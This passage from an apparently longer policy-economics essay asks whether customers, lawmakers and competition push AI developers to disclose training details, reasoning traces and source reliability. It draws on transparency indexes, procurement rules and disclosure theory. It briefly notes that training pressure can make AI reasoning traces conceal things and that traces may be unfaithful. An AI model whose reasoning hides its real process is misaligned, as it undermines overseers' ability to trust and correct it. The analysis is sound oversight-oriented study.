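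The proposal leaves out pressure on the trace during training, the disclosure most directly relevant to accidental grading. Davies and Bearman scored 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how informative each was and whether outsiders could verify it. This one got 5 for informativeness, because such pressure is the best-documented cause of traces that conceal things. It got only 1 for verifiability and 12 out of 25 overall, because outsiders can't check it and companies consider the details of their training highly sensitive.

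## Do business customers, open-weight rivals and lawmakers press harder than individual users?

A developer loses little money by refusing one user's request to see a reasoning trace. But a bank or a government department may pay the developer millions of dollars a year, and can make disclosure a condition of the sale. If such pressure works, we would expect companies that sell AI mainly to businesses to disclose more than companies that sell it to consumers.

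Companies that sell mainly to businesses led the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index by a wide margin. But Wan and colleagues scored only four such companies, and their lead could have several causes other than pressure from business customers.

### How the index works

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question about what a company has published on its main model, and each yes earns one point. For example, a company earns the point for public datasets only if it names the five largest it used. Thirty-four indicators concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and paid human work. Thirty concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

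Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to the record, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points.

All indicators count equally, and only one covers whether users can see the text a model writes on the way to its answer, so a company that published every reasoning trace would gain a single point. A high score is therefore evidence of general openness, but a high-scoring company's customers may still be unable to see how its model reached an answer.

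The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the index itself changed. Wan and colleagues kept nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, often with a stricter standard. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities vaguely, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The mix of companies also changed, with four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that average 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to 49.

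Despite that smaller overall fall, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and the score of Writer, which sells AI tools to large companies, rose from 56 to 72. The average for the other seven companies fell from about 54 to 39. Stricter questions explain part of that drop, but some companies did stop publishing information. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

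Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) summarises the edition that was still the latest in early December 2026. Its scores describe models such as Claude 4 and o3, which their developers have since replaced, and the companies may have become more or less open since then.

### Do business customers explain the gap?

The table gives each company's total and the share of points it earned for explaining how it acquired its training data and what computing power it used.

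| Company | Sells mainly to | Total | Acquiring data | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | Businesses | 72 | 58% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | 66 | 92% | 22% |
| Anthropic | Both | 46 | 25% | 0% |
| Google | Both | 41 | 33% | 11% |
| Amazon | Businesses | 39 | 17% | 11% |
| OpenAI | Both | 35 | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | Both | 32 | 17% | 44% |
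| Meta | Consumers | 31 | 33% | 22% |
| Alibaba | Both | 26 | 17% | 11% |
| Mistral | Both | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | Consumers | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Both | 14 | 0% | 11% |

The four companies that sell to businesses score 68 on average, compared with 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers and 23 for the two consumer companies. They earned around five times as many points as the rest on what went into the model. IBM earned all 34 points in that category, and Stanford HAI notes that it is the only company that gives outsiders such as auditors access to its training data.

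Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want this information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. IBM appeals to this concern in its advertising with the line "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust." A list of datasets would be much less useful to a consumer choosing a chatbot.

Wan and colleagues' method of collecting information may also have helped the business sellers. All four wrote their own reports for the index, so they could release facts that outsiders could not have found. The researchers had to compile reports for six of the other nine companies. But the remaining three, Google, OpenAI and Meta, also wrote their own reports and average only 36, so the business sellers still score higher when the comparison is limited to companies that did so.

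The scoring rules may have helped too. A company could earn some points by explaining that it lacked the information and naming who held it. IBM and Writer said they know little about how their models are used because their customers run them. Both scored far above average on usage, although no company in the index published detailed figures on how much people use its model.

Company size doesn't explain the lead. The six established technology companies average 41 on the published scores and the seven start-ups average 40, with the start-ups' scores ranging from 14 for Midjourney to 72 for Writer.

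How much a company has to lose by disclosing probably matters more. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own model at $7 million to $8 million. Describing a model like that gives away less than describing one that cost hundreds of millions. Wan and colleagues also found that the developers thought to use the most computing power were the most secretive about how much they used.

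Amazon is a useful test because it sells its models to businesses but also competes with Google and OpenAI to build large ones. It scored no higher than Google on data acquisition, data properties or computing power. The fivefold lead therefore comes from three companies that weren't competing to build the strongest model.

Lawsuits give some developers another reason not to disclose their data sources. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and a company in that position takes a legal risk if it lists its sources. The risk is smaller for a company that is confident of its rights to the data. Customer pressure could still play a part, because IBM may have chosen its data carefully to reassure corporate lawyers.

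Some business buyers also have to answer to regulators. If a bank asks for a model's documentation because its regulator will want to see it, the bank is passing on pressure from the law. The index doesn't measure how many of IBM's or Writer's customers are in this position.

Business customers had not made AI21 Labs or Amazon open by 2023, when the two sellers scored 25 and 12 in the index's first edition and Meta led with 54. These scores are the best evidence against a simple link between business customers and openness. AI21 Labs improved greatly after the researchers began asking companies to submit reports in 2024, so the researchers' attention may have mattered as much as any customer.

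Some secretive companies that sell to businesses may also have stayed out of the 2025 edition. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, declined to take part, and one company that declined argued that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for enterprise-focused firms. If a fifth such company had joined and scored 15, the group's average would have dropped from 68 to 57. Business customers probably account for part of the gap, but four companies are too few to show how much.

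Consumers haven't visibly punished the companies that score poorly. OpenAI's score fell from 49 to 35, yet ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total at 1.2 billion by September 2026. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to over 1 billion in about the same period. These users didn't necessarily approve of the secrecy, since most have probably never heard of the index. They also had little reason to consider IBM, which had no consumer chatbot.

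### What a large buyer can ask for

Inspecting a model involves a cost that a buyer pays once, while the benefit grows with every use:

*number of uses × fall in error rate × harm per error > cost of inspection*

Suppose an inspection lets a buyer pick a model with an error rate one percentage point lower, and each error does $500 of harm. On average, a patient who asks 20 questions a year would gain $100 a year, and a hospital that asks 200,000 would gain $1 million. A $50,000 inspection would therefore be worth the price for the hospital but not for the patient.

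Professionals also seem to want different information when they are choosing a model. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. They asked the builders to pick the three most useful kinds of transparency. For an everyday question to a chatbot, 56% of the builders included at least one item about how the company documents and oversees its system, such as training data or independent audits. For choosing a model to use in a product, 77% did. The builders only had to pick items from a list, and no single item was chosen significantly more often, but the shift fits the idea that business buyers ask for documents most users ignore.

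Builders were also more satisfied with current practices. In the same survey, 53% of them said these practices met their needs very well, compared with 28% of users. Part of the difference may be that builders know where to look. About 73% of them had heard of or used system cards, compared with 29% of users. A developer can make information available to everyone by publishing a 300-page system card, but hardly any patients will read it.

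The US government is a much larger buyer than any hospital. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vought runs the White House budget office, which sets purchasing policy. His *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) then required agencies to ask sellers for the model's rules of acceptable use, a card describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs.

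Agencies can also ask for more, including the standing instructions a developer gives its model, the results of bias tests, and features that make a model cite its sources. The contract should let an agency end the deal if a seller refuses to fix a violation. Individual subscribers don't have that kind of power over OpenAI or Google.

The compulsory requests are modest, however, because large developers already publish most of these documents. Vought also advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible. The order grew out of a political dispute about bias, so an official who follows it has little reason to ask whether a reasoning trace is faithful. The order does require models to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete, a behavior consumers seldom seem to reward.

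The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, went further in March 2026 with a draft contract clause. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require an AI system that reasons in steps to summarise those steps, including its decision points. A system that sent a question to a particular model would have to record which one and why, and a system that searched for information would have to supply direct links and the relevant excerpts.

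The draft would also require sellers to provide tools for keeping detailed records of how the system processed government data. Officials could run their own tests on the working product at any time. Sellers would have to make a reasonable effort to give officials 30 days to try a major new version before removing the old one. ChatGPT users had none of these protections when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025.

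Even so, GSA asked for a summary of the reasoning, not the raw trace. The request went beyond what Claude Code shows users by default, but a developer could meet it with the kind of summary it already produces. An excerpt from each source would be a bigger change, because an official could compare it with the answer without opening a link.

The industry pushed back, and GSA published a narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the changes. The clause would now apply only when a language model processes government data, and not when the AI is a minor part of an ordinary product such as a word processor. Sellers wouldn't have to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets, and they would get written notice and a chance to fix a problem before losing a contract over bias. It is unclear from the law firm's account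 whether the duty to summarise reasoning survived.

The revision, on which GSA took comments until August, was only a partial retreat. PilieroMazza (2026), another law firm, judged the duties more detailed and enforceable for the companies the clause still covers. But if sellers can get the US government to soften its terms, a medium-sized hospital will probably have to accept whatever documents the developer offers.

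Information that a business buyer gets may also stay with that buyer. Under GSA's first draft, sellers could give officials documents in confidence, and officials couldn't normally publish them. The patient with the sore back would benefit if her hospital used such documents to reject a bad model, but she couldn't use them to choose her own chatbot. This may explain why a company that sells to businesses might refuse to join a public index while telling its customers a lot.

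Public buyers can also compare models before negotiating. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, includes 21 questions about documentation, based on the European Union's AI Act. The 39 models averaged 26.9 points out of 42. Meta's Llama 3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 31, about three-quarters of the maximum, while Meta's Llama 4 earned less than a third of the points in Wan and colleagues' index. The two results cover different models and questions, so both can be right, but a seller will naturally show customers the more flattering one.

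Apertus 70B came first in the German test, with 38 points. A public consortium in Switzerland designed it with the AI Act in mind, trained it on public supercomputers, and released the weights, data and code. It is therefore a better example of what public money and regulation can produce than of what customer demand can.

### Paying to look inside a model

If business buyers wanted inspectable systems badly enough, some would pay specialists to examine models for them. Goodfire, an American start-up, sells tools and research for interpreting the activity inside AI models. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. The funding suggests that investors expected a market, but it doesn't show that customers were already paying. Revenue would be a better measure of demand, but Goodfire doesn't appear to have published any figures.

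Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, was one of Goodfire's commercial customers and used its methods to detect personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Rakuten wanted a reliable filter, and might have been just as happy with one that revealed nothing about how the model worked. This is derived demand again, and it paid for some interpretability work, but it could disappear as soon as someone offered a better filter that didn't use interpretability.

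The market is also limited because not every worried business can become a customer. Goodfire's methods require access to a model's internal activity, so a bank that pays to use Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra can't hire Goodfire to examine the model unless its developer agrees. The obvious customers are therefore AI developers and the organisations that run open-weight models.

### Why people choose open-weight models

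Anyone who wants a model they can inspect can now choose one that isn't far behind the best closed models. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The gap can be wider for particular skills, and in October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

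These models can also be cheaper than closed ones. According to Mozilla, the best open model came within three points of the closed leader on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at 60% of the price. A company may therefore switch to an open model to examine it, to save money, or for both reasons, and the switch alone doesn't show which.

Usage data suggest that many people use open-weight models for reasons other than inspecting them. OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many models, reported in late 2025 that open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic. More than half of that open-weight use was role-play, such as conversations with fictional characters. People who use a model through OpenRouter are renting it from a host. They can usually read its raw reasoning trace, but they can't examine its internal activity any more than they could with a closed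 model.

Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, introduces the report with examples of people controlling their own AI. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves where there is no signal. Krikorian writes that these users "own it, and that is the whole idea". Mozilla campaigns for open AI and chose its examples, so it had good reason to include people who wanted to look inside a model if it had good stories about them.

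A hospital might run a model on its own computers for similar reasons. Patients' records would never leave the building, and nobody could withdraw the model overnight. The hospital could also examine the model closely, but if it installed the model for privacy, it might never do so.

If people chose open-weight models mainly to understand them, we would also expect their developers to compete on documentation. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, tested something close to this by scoring 41 releases up to August 2026 on 24 of the index's indicators, all about how developers initially train a model. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times.

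DeepSeek, whose open release pushed OpenAI to show more reasoning, scored 6 out of 24 for each of its first three releases and then 5, 4 and 3. Meta listed the data sources for its first Llama model and the share from each, but later reports contain no equivalent list. The 27 open-weight releases averaged about 5 points, and none included training code. Another 14 releases, which Islam and Zaman classed as open source because their makers also shared training code and data, averaged 16. The gap is partly due to this definition, since sharing code and data also earned points.

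Some of the falls in scores may be smaller than they look, because Islam and Zaman gave a new release no credit for an older report unless the developer stated that the details still applied. People can also test a downloaded model thoroughly without knowing what went into it. But the scores provide little evidence that users are pressing developers of open-weight models to explain how they trained their models.

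How a closed developer can respond to open rivals depends on why its customers leave. If they leave for a cheaper model, OpenAI can win them back by cutting its prices. If they leave because they want to run a model privately, it can offer stronger guarantees about their data. It has to become more inspectable only for customers who leave because they can't inspect its models, and those appear to be a minority.

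### Laws and resident assessors

Lawmakers have forced companies to disclose information few customers had asked for. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for managing severe risks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to lead its enforcement in November, Crowell & Moring reported.

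Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can check whether a company's conduct matches its statements, which readers can't tell from its published framework.

None of these three laws gives users a right to see a reasoning trace or guarantees that a link supports a claim. They mostly concern disasters, such as an AI system helping someone build a weapon. Such disasters would hurt many people who had never used the product, so we wouldn't expect customers to have been the main force behind the laws. Users may have influenced legislators as voters, but that is a different kind of pressure from cancelling a subscription.

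The market has produced little disclosure of training data, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of it, with penalties due from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expected this requirement to raise scores in later editions of the index. They also report that the index informed the Act's transparency requirements. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, was among the 13 experts who wrote the code of practice that helps developers comply. Researchers' influence on these rules is therefore easier to document than customers' influence.

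Laws can also make customers more demanding. The German test takes its questions from the AI Act, so a city that buys a chatbot can ask for documents without working out what they should contain. Once Illinois requires audits, a hospital in Ohio could ask a developer for the results.

The most intrusive new checks are voluntary. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

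These assessors could learn things that no business customer has obtained by contract, but there is no public evidence that customers prompted the arrangements. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, which suggests that it had public oversight in mind. Investors, employees and safety researchers also had reasons to want outside checks. A large contract that required an embedded assessor would be good evidence of a customer's influence, but no such contract is publicly known.

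## When does competition make sellers disclose without being forced?

In theory, sellers should often disclose the quality of their products even when no business buyer or lawmaker asks, because buyers can take a seller's silence as a sign that it has something to hide. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) present versions of this argument. It predicts that all sellers but the worst will disclose their quality, which economists call unravelling.

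### How unravelling works

Suppose many developers sell chatbots whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own quality and can prove it for free. Buyers pay $1 a month for each point of quality they expect.

If no developer discloses, buyers expect average quality and pay $50 for any chatbot. A developer with a quality of 80 can do better by proving it and charging $80, and every other developer above 50 also gains by disclosing. Once they have all disclosed, buyers know that the silent developers have a quality between 0 and 50, so they pay only $25 for a silent developer's chatbot. Now every developer above 25 gains by disclosing, which cuts the average quality of those still silent to 12.5, and the process repeats. After ten rounds, only developers with a quality below 0.1 are still silent.

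Buyers who reason this way don't have to wait for the rounds to happen. In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague about how many are in it but can't lie. If the seller promises "at least six", a careful buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty.

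Grossman's seller has no competitors. He thought it fairly obvious that good sellers would disclose to stand out from bad ones, and was more interested in showing that a monopolist would disclose too. If he is right, even a developer with no serious rival should reveal how good its product is. But the argument needs four assumptions:

1. Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
2. Buyers can check what the seller discloses.
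3. Buyers know that the seller has the information.
4. Buyers are sceptical of sellers who stay silent.

### When disclosure has a cost

A seller who has to pay to disclose will do so only if

*own quality − cost of disclosure > average quality of silent sellers*

Suppose disclosure costs each chatbot developer $10. In the first round, a silent developer still earns $50, so only developers with a quality above 60 disclose. The average quality of the silent developers falls to 30, so those above 40 disclose, then those above 30, then those above 25. The process stops at 20, when the silent developers average 10 and a developer with a quality of exactly 20 nets $10 whether or not it discloses.

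In this example, the stopping point is always twice the cost of disclosure. If disclosure cost $25, the worse half of developers would stay silent, and if it cost $50, all of them would, since even the best developer would have only $50 left after disclosing. Grossman knew that his result fails when disclosure is costly, and told readers to treat his case against disclosure laws with "extreme caution".

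### When buyers can't check

Much of what buyers want to know is harder to verify than the weight of a diamond. Grossman describes a doctor who would need to give a patient years of medical training to explain his contribution to ulcer research. The doctor could instead say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but any other doctor could say the same. AI developers face a similar choice between long technical documents that few customers can follow and short claims, such as "trustworthy", that nobody can test.

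Grossman's solution was a warranty. A lawyer who can't prove her skill can offer to charge $10,000 if she wins and only $1,000 if she loses. Clients can easily see whether she won, and a bad lawyer would lose money on the offer. A developer could similarly promise to pay for the harm its chatbot's mistakes cause, so customers wouldn't need to inspect anything. This would suit the many Americans who told Anthropic's pollsters they wanted companies held liable.

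But a warranty works only if both sides can tell when the product has failed. If the patient's kidneys get worse after she takes ibuprofen, she may struggle to show that the chatbot's advice was the cause, and the developer could reply that she described her illness badly. Grossman was surprised that sellers didn't offer warranties more often, noting that people can buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sold them the burglar alarm.

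### When the seller may not know

Silence is less suspicious if the seller might have nothing to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* studies buyers who are unsure both how good a product is and whether the seller knows. It finds that unravelling, in which suspicion of silence pushes sellers to disclose, breaks down.

Suppose half of the chatbot developers have never measured their quality, and buyers can't tell which ones. These developers have an average quality of 50 and have to stay silent, so a developer that knows its quality is 30 can hide among them. The process now stops at about 41, the average quality of all the silent developers, because any developer that knows its quality is lower earns more by staying silent.

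A developer that expects a bad result can also avoid running the test. It can then truthfully say that it doesn't know the result, and customers can't easily tell whether it skipped the test on purpose. They would have good reason to suspect it did only if they knew the test was cheap and that competent developers normally ran it.

### When buyers trust silence too much

Even if the first three assumptions hold, buyers have to draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this in a simple laboratory game. A sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then had to act without knowing what the sender had withheld.

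Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback, so it made sense for senders to withhold bad news.

In the chatbot example, suppose half the buyers assume a silent developer is average and pay $50, while the other half reason correctly. Every developer below 33 then stays silent. The trusting buyers overpay for the worst products, and the sceptical ones can't prevent it.

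Film studios provide a test outside the laboratory. They usually show films to critics before release, but sometimes skip this step, which the industry calls a cold opening. If cinemagoers reasoned as Grossman's buyers do, they would expect a film without reviews to be terrible, and studios would gain nothing by withholding it from critics. *To Review or Not to Review* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) examined 1,303 widely released films and found that cold opening was associated with 10% to 30% more US box-office revenue.

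Cold openings do seem to have fooled some cinemagoers. Fans rated cold-opened films about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than comparable films that critics had seen in advance, according to the team's follow-up paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013). The extra revenue was also smaller abroad, especially in Mexico, where films usually opened later and American reviews were already available.

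Brown and colleagues explain this with a model in which people think only a few steps ahead. If film quality runs from 0 to 100, a cinemagoer who never wonders why a film has no reviews expects a 50. One who realises that studios withhold below-average films from reviewers, but thinks no further, expects a 25. This model fitted the data better than one in which everyone follows the reasoning to its conclusion.

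The studios may have had other reasons for choosing which films to hide from critics, so the extra revenue doesn't prove that hiding them made money. For example, a bad film with an excellent trailer might do well at first with or without reviews. But studios would presumably advertise such a film heavily, and Brown and colleagues found that unusually high advertising spending went with lower revenue for films hidden from critics. The extra revenue was also clear only from 2006 onwards.

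Studios still showed about nine in ten films to critics, including many bad ones, so unravelling was extensive even though some of the audience was naive. But the share of films withheld from critics before release rose from about 6% in 2000–2005 to 18% in 2006–2009. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios gradually learned how little audiences inferred from missing reviews, which would mean that experience helped sellers more than buyers.

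A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence", meaning what a seller's failure to disclose suggests about its product. That may be harder with AI than with films. Filmgoers disappointed by a film released without reviews can become more suspicious of the next one, but chatbot users who never see the hidden reasoning can't learn from experience whether to be suspicious when it is withheld.

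### How far AI features meet the assumptions

Links to sources come closest to meeting the conditions for unravelling. They are easy to show, anyone can open them, and users can see at once whether a search chatbot provides them. All the leading chatbots that search the web now show them, though competition wasn't the only reason.

But users also need to know how often the linked pages support the claims. Developers haven't had to reveal that, so competition has made links common without making them reliable. A user can check one link but would need to check hundreds to estimate the rate. Users also don't know whether a developer has measured the rate, so they have little reason to think worse of one that doesn't publish it.

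Developers can't hide much about how their models state uncertainty, because firms such as Artificial Analysis measure how often models guess, with or without the developers' consent. We would still expect the best performer to advertise its result, since unravelling starts when the best sellers disclose. Yet Google didn't mention Gemini 4 Argon's low rate of guessing in the line at the top of its announcement. The worked example assumes that buyers pay more for each point of quality, and Google may have doubted that they would pay much for a low rate of guessing.

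Raw reasoning traces fit all four assumptions poorly. Publishing them may help rivals copy the model. Readers can't tell whether a trace is faithful, and the developer may not know either. Few users seem to regard a hidden trace as a bad sign, and users who have never heard of traces can't draw that conclusion.

Copying also makes disclosure most costly for the best developers, because rivals gain most from copying their models. Suppose that in the chatbot example disclosure is free for developers below 80, but those above 80 would lose $60 by disclosing. Even the best would then have at most $40 left, while silence earns about $43, so everyone above 80 stays silent. Developers below 43 also stay silent, and only those between 43 and 80 disclose. Sceptical buyers can no longer assume that a silent developer is a bad one, since it might be one of the best. This looks more like the actual market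 than simple unravelling does. Hardly anyone concludes from OpenAI's hidden reasoning traces that its models reason badly, especially when the models do well on public tests.

DeepSeek's release of R1 led to something like one round of unravelling, because OpenAI's brief overview looked poor beside R1's full trace. The process stopped once OpenAI offered a longer summary.

Measurements of how informative the traces are would be a better candidate for voluntary disclosure, because they are easy to publish and outside assessors could check them. But as long as developers run different tests, a developer with a poor result on one test can publish a good result on another without appearing to withhold anything.

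Developers usually know a lot about their training data, but disclosing it can expose them to copyright claims. The Foundation Model Transparency Index makes it easier to notice when they don't disclose it, though this pressures a company only if its customers have heard of the index.

### When two firms would rather explain less

In the unravelling argument, information about quality helps customers decide what to buy. An explanation can also be part of the product. A rejected borrower may want to know why the bank turned her down, even if she already knows how accurate its AI is. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) modelled competition between firms whose products include explanations in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, and found that firms may hold back part of an explanation even if it is free to provide and every customer wants it.

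Their model has two firms, which could be banks that use AI to decide on loans. Each firm has a method of explaining its decisions. One might list the factors that counted against a borrower, while the other describes what would have changed the result. Some customers find the first method more useful and others prefer the second. The firms decide how fully to explain, then how much to invest in quality, and finally what price to charge. Each customer picks the firm that gives her the higher value:

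*value = taste for quality × quality − price − t × distance × (1 − share explained)*

Here *distance* measures, from 0 to 1, how far the firm's method is from the one that suits the customer, and *t* is how much a poor fit bothers customers in general. A fuller explanation makes the fit matter less. For example, if a bank explains every factor in its decision, all customers find what they need, whichever method it uses.

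When both firms explain everything, customers benefit, but the firms are in danger because they have to compete on price. If both explain only partly, each has customers who prefer its method and will pay a little more for it. Full explanation removes that preference.

Mohammadi and colleagues calculated what unregulated firms with different methods would do when customers choose mainly by explanation. Both firms explain to the same extent:

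*share explained = 1 − 1 ÷ (36 × β × t)*

β is higher when quality costs more to produce. The share is always below 1, even though explaining costs nothing, but it gets closer to 1 as customers care more about explanations.

For example, suppose *t* is $180 and β is 1/360. In the model, the firms then explain 17 of the 18 factors in a decision. Each firm charges $10 and serves half of the customers, so it takes in $5 for every customer in the market and spends half of that on quality.

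Now suppose a law requires both firms to explain all 18 factors, including the last one. The price falls to zero, but each firm still spends $2.50 per customer on quality to keep up with the other. Both lose money and leave the market, so customers lose the product.

A mandate can also fail when the firms use the same method. With the same figures, if the law requires more than about 89% of a full explanation, no combination of prices and qualities is stable, because one firm can always gain by changing its price or quality. Mohammadi and colleagues count this as a bad outcome, but customers might get cheap loans for a while if it leads to a price war.

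The firms may also explain to different extents. Mohammadi and colleagues considered a policy under which the regulator sets a standard for explanations and each firm decides whether to meet it. When customers choose mainly by explanation and the firms use the same method, only the firm with the better product meets the standard. That firm attracts the customers whom the shared method suits badly, since they gain most from a fuller explanation, and the other firm keeps those whom the method already suits. Both make more money than if neither explained, because they no longer sell the same thing.

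If the firms use different methods and the standard is high enough, again only the better firm explains. It raises its quality and price and wins customers, while its rival lowers both and earns less. The rival would do no better by explaining too, because that would bring back price competition.

The paper's results support a weaker case against regulation than its title suggests. In the invented example, the firms already explain 94% of each decision without a law, and they would still break even at 97%. The harm comes from requiring the last few per cent. Mohammadi and colleagues found that a mandate set at the right level was generally at least as good for society as the optional standard. A lawmaker could reasonably conclude that explanations should be compulsory but needn't be complete.

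The *Marketing Science* version of *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2025) judges policies by how well customers do, leaving out firms' profits. It finds that flexible rules work better than either compulsory full explanation or no regulation. Malik said customers might prefer companies not to explain everything, because this "could lead to better products" (Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*). When firms can't stand out by their explanations, they have either more reason to compete on quality or less money to spend on it, depending on the case.

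The model leaves out much of what makes AI explanations difficult. In it, explanations are always true, and customers know how complete each one is before they buy. It also leaves out copying by rivals, because Mohammadi and colleagues knew of no documented case in which explanations had helped a rival. Leading developers have since reported attempts to extract their models' reasoning.

The chatbot market may also differ from markets in which firms hold back, because its customers may choose mainly by quality. In that case, the model predicts that explanations don't affect profits, so firms lose nothing by explaining fully and a mandate makes no difference. The German survey suggests that AI assistants are closer to this case, since minor costs were enough to offset the appeal of explanations. If so, a wish to avoid price competition doesn't explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stop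 at summaries. Drawbacks of disclosure that the model leaves out, above all the risk of copying, are a more likely reason.

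## What did disclosure do in other markets?

Economists have measured what happened when restaurants, food makers, coffee sellers and app developers disclosed things that buyers can't easily find out for themselves. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure works when people can easily use the information in a decision they are already making and sellers respond to those decisions. Their model case was the hygiene grade that Los Angeles restaurants post in their windows.

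### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors already scored every kitchen out of 100, taking off, for example, 5 points for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for signs of cockroaches. Now 90 points or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card showing its score.

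In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) combined the inspection results with confidential sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before grades were posted, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene score did. Once posting them was compulsory, restaurants with an A earned 5.7% more than before, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Those with a B earned 0.7% more, and those with a C earned about 1% less. Diners evidently cared about hygiene but couldn't act on it until they saw a grade at the door.

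Inspection scores rose too, from an average of about 75 in the first half of the period to 90 by the end. Much of the rise came from changes to the scoring rules, but after accounting for those, Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points to compulsory posting.

Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Until they did, restaurants there received a card but could choose whether to display it. Their scores rose by 3.25 points, almost as much as where posting was compulsory. Unravelling could explain this, but so could owners cleaning up for a rule they expected soon.

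The revenue figures also suggest that diners weren't very suspicious of restaurants that didn't post a grade. Where posting was voluntary, an A raised revenue by only 3.3%, and restaurants with a B or C didn't do significantly worse than those with an A. News reports had stressed that posting was compulsory, so diners may not have realised that a restaurant without a card could be hiding its grade. Similarly, chatbot users who have never heard of reasoning traces wouldn't realise that a developer could be hiding them.

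The scores may also have risen because inspectors became more lenient while the kitchens stayed the same, since the difference between 89 and 90 points was now worth thousands of dollars to the owner. To test this, Jin and Leslie counted hospital admissions for foodborne illness. They reported that the grades had cut admissions by about 20%, which would mean that the kitchens really were cleaner.

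### Did fewer people get food poisoning?

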